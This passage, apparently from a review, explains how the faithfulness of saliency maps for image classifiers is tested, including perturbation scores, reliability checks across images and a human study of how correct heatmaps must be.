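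ARCC's ranking of methods also varies greatly between networks. On ImageNet photographs, DeepLIFT scored best of the ten methods for VGG11 (0.54) and worst for the Swin transformer (0.07). The photographs have no ground truth, so this could reflect a real difference in fidelity or a difference in how the two networks respond to missing pixels.

An earlier test used a model simple enough to read. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels. Their ground-truth map marks the pixels that the tree checked on its way to the output, weighted by how useful each question had been in training. They gave these maps to four perturbation scores, first for images of shapes on black and then for shapes on textured backgrounds:

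| Score | Value they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The researchers conclude that none of the four scores is reliable enough for real use. The change between backgrounds is better evidence for this than the low values on black backgrounds. The same procedure produced the maps both times, yet three of the four scores became much worse. Black patches blend into a black background but are unlike anything in a textured image. The low values on black backgrounds don't prove the scores unreliable, because region perturbation is the average drop in the output, so even a perfect map need not reach 1. The weights in the map also measure how useful a question about a pixel was in training, which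 can differ from how much altering that pixel changes the output.

Medical images have the same problem. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, calculated deletion scores, where lower is better, for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they replaced the removed patches with extreme black values, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random map scored 0.355. When they made the transformer ignore the patches, the random map scored 0.512 and the two best methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, both scored 0.336. They conclude that the ranking depends strongly on how patches are removed, but these two methods led in all four versions of the test, with scores too close to rank one above the other. How patches were removed had more effect on whether the test could distinguish any method from chance than on which methods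 scored best.

### Whether a score is consistent from image to image

When there is no known answer, researchers can still check whether a score is consistent. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed three measures of reliability from psychological testing. They treated each image as an examiner who gives the same set of tests (the saliency methods) to one subject (the network).

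- **Inter-rater reliability** is high if every image puts the methods in the same order.
- **Inter-method reliability** is high if the methods find the same images easy or difficult.
- **Internal consistency** is high if different scores agree about the same maps.

They measured the first with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement they observed between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If all the images produce the same ranking, α is 1. If the rankings are random, it is about 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The other two measures are rank correlations.

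Tomsett and colleagues applied these checks to a small convolutional network, using 10,000 tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. They compared four saliency methods and an edge map. The highest α for any perturbation score was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge map, which tended to get the same rank on every image. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered the 0.37 to 0.13.

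Different scores also gave opposite rankings. When the researchers removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colour. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, where a good method should keep the output unchanged for as long as possible, the edge map and a relative of LRP did best and gradient times input came last. One reason is that an edge map gives low relevance to large areas of plain colour, which the network can often do without. Another is that the second test began with the most negative pixels, which a method may have marked as important evidence against the class.

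A low α means that a method's average score is a poor guide to its map of the next image. It doesn't prove that the score is wrong, because one method might really be better for a frog and another for a truck, and a valid score should then rank the methods differently for the two images. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested only one network, so their results show that the scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

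Fresz and colleagues applied the same check to their mosaics, where the location of the right photographs is known. For eight methods, ranked by the share of positive relevance on the requested class, α was:

| Photographs in the mosaic | ResNet-50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Random ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

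The ranking is fairly consistent when the network can easily tell the classes apart. It is close to random for mosaics of the two dog breeds, where features of one breed also count as evidence for the other and the ground truth is doubtful. For the other two kinds of mosaic, the consistency values are higher than any Tomsett and colleagues found. This suggests that a known location can make scores more consistent, although the two studies also used different images and methods.

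High consistency can also be misleading. Fresz and colleagues measured what share of the relevance on the requested class was positive, and for the dog mosaics α was 0.98 on ResNet-50. A method that rarely produces negative values would score almost perfectly on every mosaic, wherever it placed its relevance. The near-perfect agreement may therefore reflect only how many negative values each method tends to produce. B-cos networks, which have built-in saliency maps, illustrate the problem. They placed positive relevance well but marked almost nothing as negative, so they scored close to zero on a measure that rewards negative relevance on the wrong photographs.

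Different saliency methods also failed on different images. With cats and cars, the correlations between methods were mostly near zero, and even Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had a correlation of only 0.54. For ImageNet mosaics, Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP, but say both have clear weaknesses.

Some researchers have changed their practice in response to such findings. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left Average Drop out of their November 2026 study because of a flaw that other researchers identified in 2024. Sarpong and Commey, citing Tomsett and colleagues, advise reporting several scores and any disagreements between them. Using several scores makes it harder for a bad map to look good, but if two scores disagree, the user still has to decide which one to trust.

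### How correct a map has to be to help people

Even a perfect correctness score would matter little if users couldn't learn anything from the maps. In March 2026, Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could learn from them in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, giving 200 people heatmaps whose correctness the researchers controlled exactly. They used wavy lines instead of photographs so that nobody could get the answer by recognising an object.

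Each line had 200 points and contained either a peak or a valley 30 points wide, which determined its class. Random ups and downs of similar size made this feature hard to find without help. A fully correct heatmap covered the feature but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley. For three other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it overlapped the feature by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the simulated classifier's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

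| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop from 100% to 70% correctness was clear, and there was little room for a further drop below 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the true loss could be anywhere from zero to about 15 percentage points. Baer and colleagues suggest that heatmaps stop being useful below some threshold between 100% and 70%. If so, a small improvement in a method's score might help users a lot or not at all, depending on whether it crosses that threshold.

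Some people predicted poorly even with fully correct heatmaps. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. People also judged their own understanding poorly. With 55% correct heatmaps, 37% said they understood how the classifier worked, although their predictions were barely better than chance. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% said they understood.

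Applying the 70% figure to saliency maps of photographs would be a mistake. At that level, the highlight misses nine of the 30 points in a peak that is already hard to tell from the random ups and downs, but someone who sees most of a dog highlighted can easily fill in the rest. Earlier image studies summarised by Baer and colleagues found no clear link between a method's correctness scores and how well people predicted a network's answers. Those studies compared existing methods, whose maps also differed in detail and appearance, so they couldn't isolate the effect of correctness. Nobody has yet repeated the controlled experiment with photographs. That experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the 55% correct heatmaps were useless or actively misleading.
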